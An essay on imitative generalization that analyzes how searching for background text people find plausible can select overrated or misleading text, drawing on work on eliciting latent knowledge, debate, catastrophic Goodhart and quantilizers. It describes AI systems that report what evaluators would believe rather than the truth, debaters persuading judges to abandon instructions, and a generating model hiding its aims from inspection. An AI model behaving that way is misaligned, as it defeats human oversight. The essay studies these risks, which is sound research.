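# Optimizing Background Text for Human Plausibility: The Goodhart Risk in Imitative Generalization

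## The proposal and the worry about it

Imitative generalization is a proposed way of training AI systems so that people can read, judge and use what a system has learned from a large body of data. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed it in 2020 as "learning the prior". Some months later, his colleague Beth Barnes gave it its present name and explained it more simply. A computer searches candidate texts about the world for one that people find believable and that also helps them predict facts already on record. People then take that text as given when they answer new questions, and an AI system learns to imitate their answers. The worry is that this search may find text that people believe for bad reasons.

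### Why search for a text at all

Suppose a planner has several years of forecasting questions with known outcomes and wants forecasts for the coming years. The usual method is to train a neural network on the old questions and run it on the new ones. But many different rules would fit the old outcomes, and the one the network learns depends on details of training that have little to do with what a sensible person would believe after studying the same record.

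Christiano's alternative starts from that person. If the record is short, someone can read all of it, draw the lessons and make the forecasts. If there are too many new questions for one forecaster, researchers can have people answer a random sample and train a model to imitate those answers. The model then faces only the kind of question it saw in training, where neural networks are most reliable. But nobody can read a record of billions of examples, so the proposal replaces that reading with a background text, which sets out the lessons of the data in a few pages or, in more ambitious versions, a whole library.

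The second reason concerns honesty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers add a component, the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" converts the system's own information about the diamond into an answer, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the camera has a fault no person would notice. The human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe, whatever information the system holds. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better because it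 reproduces them.

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, addresses the same failure. People can supply training answers only to questions they can answer, and a model may keep giving human-like answers to harder questions even when it has the information for better ones. Barnes proposes giving people a text that contains what the model has learned, so that they can label the hard questions too. Training then doesn't have to rely on how the network generalizes from easy questions to hard ones.

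### The objective

Christiano's search looks for the text z that makes this total as large as possible:

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over every pair (x, y) in D

D is the set of known examples, each pairing a question x with its right answer y. The background text z might contain explicit forecasting models, assumptions about how the world works and guesses at quantities. Prior(z) is the probability a person gives to z before seeing the data, and its logarithm is the plausibility score. P(y | x, z) is the probability the person gives to answer y on question x, taking z as true. The data term is the sum of log P(y | x, z) over all the examples in D.

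Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the formula is Bayes' rule with a constant left out: the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its probability before the evidence, times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence. The division of labour is what makes it attractive. The computer does the adding up over billions of examples, while the person only ever judges one example at a time, or the text by itself. (A text can also express uncertainty, for instance that a disease's reproduction number lies somewhere between 2 and 3. Prior(z) then becomes a measure of how far the text departs from what the person believed at the start.)

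An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose people find text A a thousand times as probable as text B, which gives A a lead of about 6.9 in natural logarithms. Suppose also that readers of B put a probability of 0.9 on the right answer to each question, while readers of A put only 0.8. B then gains about 0.12 per example and overtakes A at the 59th. With a large record, the data term therefore usually outweighs the plausibility score, which matters mainly for choosing between texts that fit the record about equally well.

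### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates this with pictures of dogs. The labelers know what a dog is but cannot tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. They have a set of correctly labeled pictures, in which every husky happens to stand on snow. In the new, unlabeled pictures, some of the huskies stand on grass.

Here z is a set of written instructions for labelling. One candidate describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. Another is to write "husky" whenever the bottom half of the picture is mostly white. Both give the right labels for the old pictures, so the data term cannot separate them. A neural network has no particular reason to favour the first, but people expect a breed's name to depend on the dog rather than the snow around it, and that expectation leads to the right label for a husky on grass.

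Training takes four steps. First, researchers ask people how plausible various candidate texts are, and how plausible various answers are if a given text is true. They train one model to imitate each kind of judgment. The model of people's plausibility scores is called the learned judge, and it is needed because a search may require far more judgments than people have time to make. Second, a computer searches for the text with the highest total, using the two models in place of people. Third, while the search runs, researchers collect human judgments on the new kinds of text it reaches and retrain both models. Fourth, people use the winning text to label a sample of the new pictures, and a final model learns to imitate their labels.

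Barnes thinks it is unreasonable to ask anyone for the probability of a long set of instructions. Instead, her labellers choose the more likely of two texts, and researchers fit a numerical score to the choices. This loses little for a search, because only differences between scores matter. However, the size of those differences depends on an assumption about how strongly a preference between two texts reflects a gap in their probabilities. That size determines how much fit to the data a given gain in plausibility can outweigh.

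The retraining in the third step addresses a familiar problem: a model that imitates human judgment well on ordinary instructions may be badly wrong on strange ones, and the search will produce strange ones. Training on new human judgments keeps the model's predictions close to what people would say about the texts now under consideration, but it doesn't correct the people's own mistakes.

### Goodhart's law, amplification and debate

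Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes the measure. A school that drills its pupils for one exam can raise their marks without teaching them much. In imitative generalization, the measure is the plausibility score, and the target is the probability a person would give the text after unlimited careful thought, which one might call the reflective prior.

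Amplification extends what a human judge can do by splitting a question into parts that AI assistants answer and the human combines. In an April 2021 interview for Daniel Filan's podcast, Barnes gave the example of deciding where to go on holiday. One assistant looks up flight prices, another the climate, and a third the passport rules. Researchers can then train a new model to imitate the person and assistants as a team, give that model to the person as a better assistant, and repeat. Each round lets the person draw on a deeper tree of questions and sub-questions.

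Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In the holiday case, each side proposes a destination and attacks the other's. One points out that the traveller's passport will not be ready in time, and the other replies that paying for a faster passport would still cost less than the rival flight. The judge follows a single line of argument down to something a person can check, without examining the whole tree of possible arguments. Winning a debate is informative because an able opponent should have led the judge to any flaw.

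Christiano wanted one of these for the larger versions of his scheme. When z is a library, no person can read it, but two systems could debate what to predict if everything in it is true, citing short passages. They could debate the library's prior probability in the same way, though whether anyone can reliably score such a large text is a hard question.

### When false text scores well

Suppose a false sentence replaces a true one in a candidate text, raising the plausibility score by a and lowering the data term by b. The search considers only these two changes, so it keeps the false version whenever a is larger than b. If the sentence has no bearing on any known example, b is zero and any gain in plausibility is enough. If a false rule fits the known examples better than the truth does, b is negative, and the search rejects the rule only if humans find it implausible enough to outweigh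 the better fit.

So truth matters in this search only if it affects one of the two terms. A falsehood can get through without anyone intending to deceive. It may be an error that most people share, or a claim whose wording happens to persuade them, and a search through many candidates will tend to find the ones that people overrate. The harm comes later, when people apply the text to new questions and have no known answers to correct them.

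The data term does give some protection, because in imitative generalization people have to make the predictions themselves using the text, and pleasant nonsense would leave them guessing. A cruder scheme would train a model to make predictions and explain each one, and would penalize explanations that sound suspicious. Nothing in that scheme ties the explanation to the prediction, so the model could learn to attach a reassuring explanation to whatever it computes. The protection from the data term, however, covers only the known examples.

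The proposal also depends heavily on people recognizing some hypotheses as implausible. Barnes told Filan that one hypothesis that fits the training answers would simply tell people to copy the output of a big neural network. People have to mark it as implausible, because accepting it would leave them where they started, trusting a network they do not understand. They also have to reject false notes in a variant where z is a neural network with written notes on what each part detects. Barnes observes that a note calling the snow detector a husky detector would work just as well on the training pictures. She hopes people who see how the parts connect will find the note hard to believe, because nothing that detects ears or tails feeds into the supposed husky detector.

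### What the proposers assumed about people

Christiano recognized that the scheme depends on the person's prior, but he postponed that problem. To study whether machine learning can carry out the search, he treated the person as an oracle with a reasonable prior. He wrote that researchers would have to relax this assumption later, as they must in other kinds of learning from people, and he expected amplification or debate to provide much of the solution. He acknowledged that both methods would then have to produce the right prior as well as right answers, which he thought was only a slightly harder task.

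One objection is that people are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to simple statements, which is partly why they need science. Defenders of the proposal reply that no better prior is available than the considered judgment of a person with AI assistance, and that such a person could adopt a neural network's prior if they thought it was better. This is a fair answer to whose prior to use, but it doesn't settle whether that prior stays reliable when a search optimizes against it, because the best available judge of ordinary texts can still be badly wrong about the few that score highest.

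Filan raised a similar worry with Barnes. He cited Goodhart's law and asked whether AI systems optimized to convince people in debates would come up with arguments that people wrongly find convincing. Barnes agreed that this was a problem and listed things that might help. Judges could check a debater's consistency by questioning a saved copy from earlier in the debate, which has no record of what came later. Monitors could look out for dubious persuasion, designers could ban some kinds of rhetoric, and training could stop short of the most persuasive argument available. She was "still not confident that it's all fine overall". She also said that her team's work on debate had mostly assumed that judges follow their instructions, and that a debater might talk a judge out of doing so.

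The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge considers imitative generalization as one of several strategies. Christiano and colleagues describe it as searching for the change to a person's model of the world that lets the person, with AI assistants, predict best. Footnote 39 adds that they keep a penalty on changes that are improbable "as assessed by the human", to stay closer to the human prior, so the plausibility score remains. But they then suppose, for the sake of argument, that the technical difficulties can all be overcome, because they want to know whether the strategy would fail even so.

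They conclude that it might. The best predictive model may not use familiar ideas such as "diamond" or "robber", so people could not use it to answer the questions they care about. Another footnote raises a case closer to the present worry, in which the model keeps the old words but changes their meaning, which is worse if people do not notice. A person could rate such a text highly because every sentence in it looks familiar. Elsewhere in the notes, one of the three concedes that a sophisticated enough AI may be able to make a person uncertain about anything by arguing with them, and hopes that amplification or debate would guard against this, but the report does not develop the idea.

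### Where the idea stands

Barnes called imitative generalization more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and told Filan that her group had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work". A year later, *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) said it was an understatement that some details needed working out. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to pursue the proposal, and nobody seems to have run the full search.

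The problems around it are still open. In August 2026 Anthropic listed eliciting a model's latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike failures that have public benchmarks. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable. They propose modelling what the evaluator believes about the system's behaviour and using that model to interpret the feedback, which is one way to avoid assuming that the person is an oracle.

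The closest recent work, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), represents the AI system, its environment and its evaluator in a causal diagram and proves two results about training on feedback. First, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will give the answers the evaluator would believe, even where it has grounds for a different answer. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce one that matches the evaluator rather than the truth. The proofs assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so they don't cover the lost-diamond problem of the 2021 report.

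Friedl and colleagues' theorems are relevant to the case for imitative generalization, although their paper does not discuss it and the theorems concern systems that answer questions, not searches for a text. The second result depends on indifference between hypotheses that fit the data equally well, and the plausibility score is an attempt to end that indifference by letting people choose among them. The first result suggests that this creates a problem if people's judgments of plausibility contain regular, predictable errors, because the same fallible evaluators then break the tie.

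## Theory of selection: what kind of text scores highest

A person who judges the plausibility of many texts will rate some of them too high and others too low. For any one text z, this gives

S(z) = R(z) + E(z)

Here S(z) is the plausibility score, R(z) is the log of the reflective prior, and E(z) is the judging error, which is positive when the person overrates the text. All three are measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Someone who overrates a text by 3 nats thinks it about 20 times as probable as they would after careful thought.

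The search selects texts by their total score, which includes any error in people's judgments. A text is more likely to score high if people overrate it, so the winner is more likely to be overrated than a text drawn at random. People can badly overrate the winner even if their judgments of the candidates are right on average.

### Why plausibility alone is harmless

Suppose the search ignored the data and maximized S alone, and people's probabilities were coherent, meaning they obeyed the rules of probability. The probability that two claims are both true is never higher than the probability of either one, so each extra claim lowers a text's score or leaves it unchanged. A blank page or a tautology would therefore score highest, with a probability of 1 and a log probability of 0. Similarly, if z expresses uncertainty and the score penalizes departures from what the person already believed,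 the highest-scoring text repeats those beliefs.

A blank page misleads nobody, but it doesn't help anyone predict either. The data term rewards adding content that does. A claim that lowers the plausibility score by 5 nats raises the total score if it improves the fit to the known examples by more than 5 nats. Once the search has to choose among texts with content, the errors people make about that content begin to affect which text scores highest.

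Coherence also gives some protection against padding. In the comments on Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), jon_crescent asked about texts too large for anyone to read. Christiano replied that if a passage affected the new questions but none of the known ones, the model that evaluates the prior would have an incentive to look it up to show that z was more complex than necessary.

This works for a freestanding claim, but it can fail in two ways. People sometimes find a detailed story more probable than a bare one, even though adding claims can't make a story more probable. And a general rule that helps explain the known examples usually has consequences for new ones, which nobody can remove without losing the fit. For example, the description of a husky as a wolf-like dog applies to huskies on grass even if every labelled picture shows snow.

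### The best of a thousand

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) begins with a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. The example below applies that model to z, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

A search has 1,000 candidate texts that fit the known data equally well. R and E vary independently, and each is normally distributed around the average candidate with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum, the score, has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6 above the average text. Since R and E vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, so the winner is only about 2.3 better than the average text.

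A perfect judge would have found a text with an R of 3.24, so the error reduces the gain from the search by about 30 percent. The winning text is still better than almost 99 percent of the candidates. With a million candidates, the winning score rises to about 6.9, and half of it still comes from R. If the standard deviation of people's errors is twice that of R, then R contributes only about 1.4 of the 7.2 scored by the best of 1,000 texts. That contribution never falls to zero, and searching harder always brings some improvement. The main danger in this model is that somebody treats the whole score as a measure of R.

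### When a few errors are enormous

That reassuring result depends on the shape of the normal distribution. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, note that extreme values of a normal variable become rare quickly. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are at least five above it. A high total is therefore more likely to come from a fairly large R and a fairly large E than from an enormous value of either one.

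A heavy-tailed distribution, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, reverses this. Suppose, again for illustration, that R is normal but that doubling the size of a large error makes it only four times rarer. Consider two ways for a text to reach a score of 20:

- It can have an ordinary R and an error of about 20.
- It can have an R of at least 3 and an error of about 17.

Only about 1 text in 740 has an R that high, while an error of 17 is about 1.4 times as common as an error of 20. Texts with that R and an error of 17 are therefore more than 500 times rarer than average texts with an error of 20. As the score needed to pass rises, the texts that pass look more and more like average texts with one huge error.

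Thomas and Kwa call the limit of this process "catastrophic Goodhart". The proofs appear in a later paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which models the search as a random draw from all items whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose R and E are independent, R has a finite mean, and E has a heavy tail that outweighs R's by somewhat more than a linear factor. A little selection then raises the expected R of the chosen item, but as the threshold keeps rising, the expected R returns to the average for all items. If instead the tail of E shrinks faster than any exponential and R has no upper limit, the expected R grows without bound. The word "catastrophic" is a bit misleading, since the outcome is no worse than picking a text at random.

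The available evidence about which case applies to human judgments of plausibility is indirect. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which resemble the learned judge because they are networks trained to predict what people will prefer. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normally distributed across 16,000 short passages from a chat model. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings and found only small gains. They caution that their search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and that a light tail in the total score suggests a light tail in the error but does not prove it. The models were also small by today's standards and were not used to judge long documents.

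The theorems are also hard to apply directly to z, because they describe what happens as scores rise without limit, and the plausibility score is a log probability, which cannot exceed 0. They are better read as a guide to the top-scoring texts in a large pool. The limit on scores also means that R and E are not independent. If a person overrates a text by 50 nats, its reflective log probability must be −50 or lower, so the largest errors can occur only on texts that the person would consider almost impossible after careful thought.

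### Errors that depend on the text

When R and E are independent, choosing by score does at least as well on average as choosing at random, because a higher R always makes a high score more likely. If they are dependent, choosing by score can do worse than random, even if the judge is unbiased.

For example, suppose half of 1,000 candidates are clear texts with an R of 1, which people rate exactly. The other half are obscure texts with an R of −1, which people rate with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. Every clear text scores 1, while the best-rated obscure text scores about 5. The search therefore almost always picks an obscure text, with an R of −1, while a random choice would average an R of 0.

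Kwa and colleagues give a related example in a footnote, in which ratings are noisy for items of ordinary quality and exact for all others, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. They say the expected quality of the chosen item goes to zero as selection increases. By their figures, it should instead approach one, the top of the ordinary range. Either way, the gains stop even though no error has a heavy tail. They also think dependence between error and quality explains why earlier experiments found quality falling under strong optimization, even though the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

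Length is one likely source of dependence in imitative generalization. If people's errors about separate claims are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the total error has a standard deviation of 1 nat for a text of 4 claims and 10 nats for a text of 400. The data term favors long texts because they can fit more of the record, but their scores are also the most likely to be badly off. Thomas and Kwa expect a similar pattern in plans, since complicated plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. They note that the relationship can also run the other way, as with a formal proof that is excellent and easy to check, but most of what z has to convey about dogs, economies or diseases has no such proof.

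A reviewer, writing below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, argues that an expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but that extremely clever manipulation would break the usual link between the expert's opinion and the proposal's quality in a way that doesn't resemble random noise. This objection seems right. The tail theorems show that even errors that involve no manipulation can eliminate all the benefit of a search, but they don't cover errors caused by the search's effect on the text.

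### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can separate a measure from its goal. All of them could affect z.

The thousand candidates were a case of regressional failure. Selecting on an inexact measure also selects for its noise, and no choice of measure avoids this entirely. On its own, regressional failure would make z worse than its score suggests, but probably still useful.

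Extremal failure occurs when selection moves into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. People learn to judge plausibility from things that other people write. A text about protein folding that uses strange but convenient concepts may lie far outside that experience, and their sense of what sounds right may be nearly useless there. The learned judge can fail in the same way if it relies on a simple approximation that works on ordinary instructions but not on the unusual ones that score highest.

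Causal failure arises when someone acts on a measure and, in doing so, changes what made it track the goal. Careful writers tend to give exact figures and mention exceptions, and they also tend to be right, so readers have good reason to trust text with those features. A search can add the figures and exceptions directly, without the care that normally produces them. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, call causality a central question for attempts to formalize the law. It is also a practical question here, because the search writes new text instead of only choosing from what people have written.

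Adversarial failure requires another agent that has its own goals, knows the measure, and acts on that knowledge. A simple search over strings has no goals, but Christiano's more ambitious version uses a trained model to generate a text of perhaps trillions of words. If that model had learned to pursue its own aim, it could write passages that serve that aim and also appeal to the judge. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this situation, the agent's preferred feature may correlate with its aim only among the states the regulator selects, and not across all possible states.

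These mechanisms can operate together, and they require different remedies. A more precise judge reduces regressional failure but helps much less against a text that imitates the signs of care, unless the judge also stops relying on those signs.

### What the known data can rule out

The data term limits all of this wherever it applies. To see how far that goes, imagine two texts that are identical except for one clause, which is true in one and false in the other. Suppose people find the false version 3 nats more plausible. (These numbers, too, are only an illustration.)

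| Known examples that the clause affects | Cost of the false clause in fit | Net result for the false text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 nats | Wins by 3 nats |
| 6 | 3 nats | Ties |
| 100 | 50 nats | Loses by 47 nats |

On each affected example, the false text scores 0.5 nats lower than the true text, because its readers give the right answer only about 61 percent of the probability that readers of the true text give it. Although this difference is modest, a hundred such examples outweigh a twentyfold advantage in plausibility. So the plausibility score decides only the cases that the data test slightly or not at all.

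Sanghyeon Seo, in a comment on *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, gives an example in which this works well. In past wars, 50 soldiers beat 5 and 150 beat 15. Three rules fit this record: the larger side wins, an even number beats an odd number, or a side exactly ten times as large wins. The next war will be 50 against 10. The first rule predicts that the 50 will win, while the other two give no prediction beyond chance. People find the second and third rules crazy, so the search selects the first.

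In Seo's example, people's preference is reliable because they know a lot about war from outside the record. In a field where their background beliefs were wrong, their preference would be just as strong, and the record would contain just as little evidence to check it against. This is a problem because imitative generalization is meant for cases where the new questions differ from the old ones. The more they differ, the more the answers depend on clauses that the known examples never tested.

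### Two gaps, and what retraining does to them

The search actually uses the learned judge's score, which adds another error:

learned score = R(z) + E(z) + M(z)

M(z) is the difference between what the model predicts a person would say and what the person would really say. E(z), as before, is the difference between the person's judgment and the reflective prior.

Retraining on new human judgments reduces M for the kinds of text the search is currently producing. The retraining has to keep pace with the search, which will move towards whatever texts the model still overrates. Even well-trained neural networks have weaknesses of this sort. When a reader asked Christiano whether an image classifier built by his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network go wrong, he said it would. Barnes wants the models of people's plausibility scores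 and of their predictions to share weights for efficiency, which could let one strange text mislead both.

Even perfect retraining doesn't reduce E, and it can make E more important. If we extend the earlier example so that R, E and M are independent and vary equally, the best of 1,000 texts scores about 5.6, with roughly 1.9 from each part. If retraining removes M, the best text gets about 2.3 from each of R and E. Retraining was worth doing because the text is better, but people now overrate it by more than before.

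Averaging ratings from more people reduces the part of E that varies from person to person, but not the part that most people share. After enough ratings, only the shared errors remain for the search to exploit.

E may also grow with the size of z. *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that a person using a huge text to make a prediction might need only the few relevant passages, as when looking something up in an encyclopedia. Judging the probability of the whole text is harder, because the person can still work with only a small part at a time. So the data term can be fairly accurate even when the plausibility score is close to guesswork.

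### Text that works on its readers

The data term counts any effect z has on the answers of the people who predict with it, although this section has so far treated them as passive users of its claims. A reader may give the right answer because the text taught them something or because its wording pushed them towards that answer, and both count equally in the formula.

Charlie Steiner raised part of this problem in a comment on *Learning the prior*, suggesting that a large z might contain patterns that train the predicting model without looking much like human writing. Christiano replied that the predicting model only imitates what a person would answer after reading z, and that z serves only to help that person predict, so it should stay readable. This is a good answer to the worry about codes meant for machines, at least while the imitation is accurate, because a code that means nothing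 to people would not change their answers.

It does not deal with text that influences people through ordinary language. Suppose z includes the advice that good forecasters trust their first impression and that hesitation usually leads to mistakes. If first impressions happen to be right on most of the known questions, the advice improves the data term. On new questions, it discourages the doubts that would have protected the reader. Since the advice improves the data term, only the plausibility score can count against it. But the people who give that score have read the same text, including any arguments it contains for believing it. Having different people score and predict would not help much against wording that influences nearly everyone.

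In a more subtle version, the text keeps familiar words but changes their meaning. Christiano and colleagues raise this case in footnote 42 of their 2021 report. They had hoped that a search might teach people about transistors, for example, without changing their understanding of larger objects. But suppose z uses "the diamond is in the vault" to mean, in effect, "the camera will continue to show the diamond". The known examples are all recordings from that camera, so people who follow the text predict them correctly. Those who judge its plausibility read the phrase in the normal sense and see nothing odd.

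A fact-checker would have trouble with this text because no sentence in it is false when the words are read as the text uses them. People go wrong by scoring one claim and then using another. When the owner asks whether the diamond is still there, they will say yes because of a faked picture. If the word "diamond" had disappeared from z, they would at least have known that they couldn't answer. The data term would expose the change only if the record included cases where the camera was wrong and people knew it, and such cases are easiest to collect for crude tampering that everyone would notice anyway.

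### What the commenters asked

Several of these problems came up soon after Barnes published her explanation. Richard Ngo objected that people assign priors badly, which is why they need science. He worried that only people's sense of what is unlikely would keep z from filling up with specific claims about the world.

Barnes replied that an assisted person's prior is the best available, even if that means adopting a neural network's prior. Barnes also pointed out that scientists mostly collect data and check how well theories fit, but still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit.

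The usual way of training a network also searches, using a prior that nobody chose, but a person who discovers that a network has learned that white pixels mean "husky" can see that the rule is silly. Imitative generalization fails differently, because the people who overrate a text are badly placed to notice their mistake. Adopting another prior doesn't remove this problem, since people can also misjudge which prior is better. Barnes's remark about science suggests that researchers could look for the clauses on which plausibility decided the outcome and gather new data about them. That would move those clauses from the first row of the table to the last, at least where an experiment is possible.

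Ngo next objected that a large z contains many claims that may interact in complicated ways, so a person can't find its probability by scoring the claims separately and combining the results. Barnes answered that the person would have assistance and would only need to judge changes to the text, though she was unsure how serious the obstacle would be in practice.

Judging changes is easier, but the mistakes can add up. If a search makes 200 small edits and people overrate each one by only 0.1 nats, they overrate the finished text by 20 nats, or a factor of almost 500 million. They might never make a single mistake large enough to notice. Occasionally comparing the current text with a much earlier version could reveal some of this drift, but it would bring back the problem of judging large differences.

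Ngo also asked how imitative generalization differs from the cruder scheme of penalizing a model's explanations when they "sound fishy". Barnes answered that the cruder scheme doesn't tie the explanation to the prediction. Seo made the related point that in imitative generalization, the model that predicts people's guesses neither writes nor controls the explanation.

The forecasts depend on the z that people inspect, but people still give a bad z a low prior only if it sounds fishy to them. On questions unlike the known ones, a false text that sounds fine will pass in either scheme. In imitative generalization, however, people also follow the text to its conclusions themselves, which may give someone a chance to notice if those conclusions are absurd.

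A comment by Chantiel on Christiano's post concerns the adversarial case. Chantiel had read arguments that the priors in ordinary machine learning might favour hypotheses involving agents with harmful aims, and asked how anyone could learn a safe prior by starting from an unsafe one. An agent that could influence the first prior would want to influence the learned one too, and would have "an incentive" to make the learned prior look as safe as possible to any inspection tool. Chantiel thought this could be avoided only if the learning system was too weak to hide anything or the inspection tools were good enough to find what it hid.

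The premise is speculative, and such an agent could do little in a search that only compares strings written by people. The argument is stronger when a powerful model writes z, because its errors would then not be accidental, and collecting more judgments would not average them out. A high plausibility score would also be harder to interpret, since people would give one to a correct text or to a text whose author knew what they look for.

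## Theory of restrained search: sampling and staying near human-written text

A search that keeps the highest-scoring text also keeps any errors that raised its score. Some researchers conclude that searching for the highest score is itself the mistake, and that a better judge won't fix it.

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner and Garrett Baker consider AI systems in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. They argue that an actor that aims only for high ratings has a reason to look for plans the grader overrates. In their illustration, a mother gives her son a strong wish to do whatever she would rate as working hard. At first he works hard. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that involves the teacher, so he spends more time at the gym and less on his homework. Eventually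 he looks for an argument that would get him any rating he likes, which a son who valued hard work itself would have no reason to do.

Turner and Baker don't think a wiser grader would solve this problem. They argue that even if a group of enhanced humans spent 5,000 years evaluating each plan, there are so many possible plans that one would impair the group's thinking and receive an enormous rating.

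The argument is about what a trained agent wants. A program that searches over strings has no wants, but the search for z behaves much like the actor in that argument because it keeps trying texts as long as the ratings rise. The argument applies most strongly to the plausibility score and less to the data term, where the right answers come from the record rather than from anyone's opinion.

Most of the replies accept the danger but dispute the conclusion. One commenter said that planning works, so unless people agree not to use it, somebody has to find out how to get its benefits safely. Turner answered that he did not object to planning, only to making the grader's rating the goal. Another objection was that someone who picks the best of three options is still maximizing, and that people fall into cults after very little searching. Turner thought that cult members had usually met somebody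 who was optimizing ideas to win them over. When the commenter pointed to strange religions that began with sincere people asking hard questions, Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed.

The same discussion covered charitable funders, who receive proposals written to please them and respond by tightening their evaluation. Turner agreed that this makes sense in a world already full of ambitious applicants, but said that nobody designing a system from scratch should add such applicants to it. The designers of imitative generalization can design from scratch, but they can't copy the son who values hard work, because a text search would need a direct measure of whether untested claims are true, and nobody has one. They can still search less hard or search a different pool of texts.

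### One best text or many

Statisticians call the text with the highest total the maximum a posteriori estimate. Bayes' rule also gives a probability to every other candidate, and the full set of these probabilities is the posterior distribution. Someone who uses all of it predicts by averaging:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(z | D) × P(y | x, z), summed over every candidate z

Suppose one candidate text has a posterior probability of 40 percent and identifies huskies by the snow around them. Three others have 20 percent each and describe the dog in different ways. The most probable text is the snow rule, but an average over all four gives 60 percent of the weight to texts that describe the dog.

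It is unclear whether Christiano's objective produces a full posterior or a single best estimate. He wrote that z represents a full posterior, so that one text can cover a range of hypotheses. If the person thought every reproduction number between 0 and 10 equally likely, a text that confines it to between 2 and 3 would get a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, which it would have to offset by fitting the data better. Barnes has also said that Christiano never meant a single best estimate. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Christiano also described z as the set of assumptions that "works best on the historical data", and that every concrete version of the scheme seems to reduce to a single best estimate. It adopts that reading, with reservations.

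The dispute makes only a limited difference to the Goodhart risk. If Christiano's reading is right, the winning text expresses more doubt, but the search still selects the highest-scoring description of that doubt, and people still have to rate it.

Sampling texts in proportion to their posterior probability makes a bigger difference. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts with normally distributed errors, the top-scoring text was about 2.3 nats better than a typical one, and people overrated it by the same amount. For a sampled text, both figures are about 1 nat. With a million candidates, the top text's quality advantage and overrating both rise to about 3.4 nats, while the sampled text's stay near 1. Sampling therefore keeps overrating from growing as the search gets larger, but it lowers quality by as much as it reduces overrating.

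Sampling gives no such protection if errors are heavy-tailed. A text that scores 20 nats above a typical one has almost 500 million times its weight, so sampling nearly always picks the same text as maximizing. One of Turner and Baker's commenters suggested replacing maximization with softmax, which picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. Another replied that this changes nothing when one option's estimate is vastly higher than the rest.

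### Texts that people might write

Christiano expected a search over long texts to be very difficult, and suggested letting people guide it. They would write hypotheses or propose changes to the current text, and researchers would train a model to imitate them. Such a model turns a short list of numbers into a text, so the search can vary the numbers instead of the words. He hoped this search would be easier than the equivalent search over neural networks. For a text z too large for anyone to write, he proposed using amplification to train the model to explore better than humans do.

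His aim was efficiency, but the idea also matters for safety because a model of human hypotheses should seldom produce the bizarre strings that people judge least reliably. The restriction is loose, though, because the search still keeps the highest-scoring text it can find, and some lists of numbers may produce text unlike anything a person ever wrote. Human writing also includes propaganda and honest mistakes, and readers often find both convincing.

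Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, expresses the restriction as a number, q. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For z, the trusted distribution would be the texts people might write.

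Let γ(z) be the probability that a person writes z. The texts in the top fraction have a combined probability of q, so drawing only from them raises the probability of each one from γ(z) to γ(z)/q. All other texts fall to zero. No text becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm that is never negative:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from human-written text

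With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If one human draft in 100,000 would seriously mislead its readers, the quantilizer picks such a draft with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. This holds however bad the judge is, because the bound covers the worst case, in which every misleading draft ranks at the top. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm this low.

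Best-of-n selection has a similar limit if people write all the drafts. A misleading text can win only if it is among the n drafts, so the chance that one wins is at most n times the chance that a single draft is misleading. The best of 1,000 human drafts may therefore be much safer than the best of 1,000 texts from a program that has already searched for high scores.

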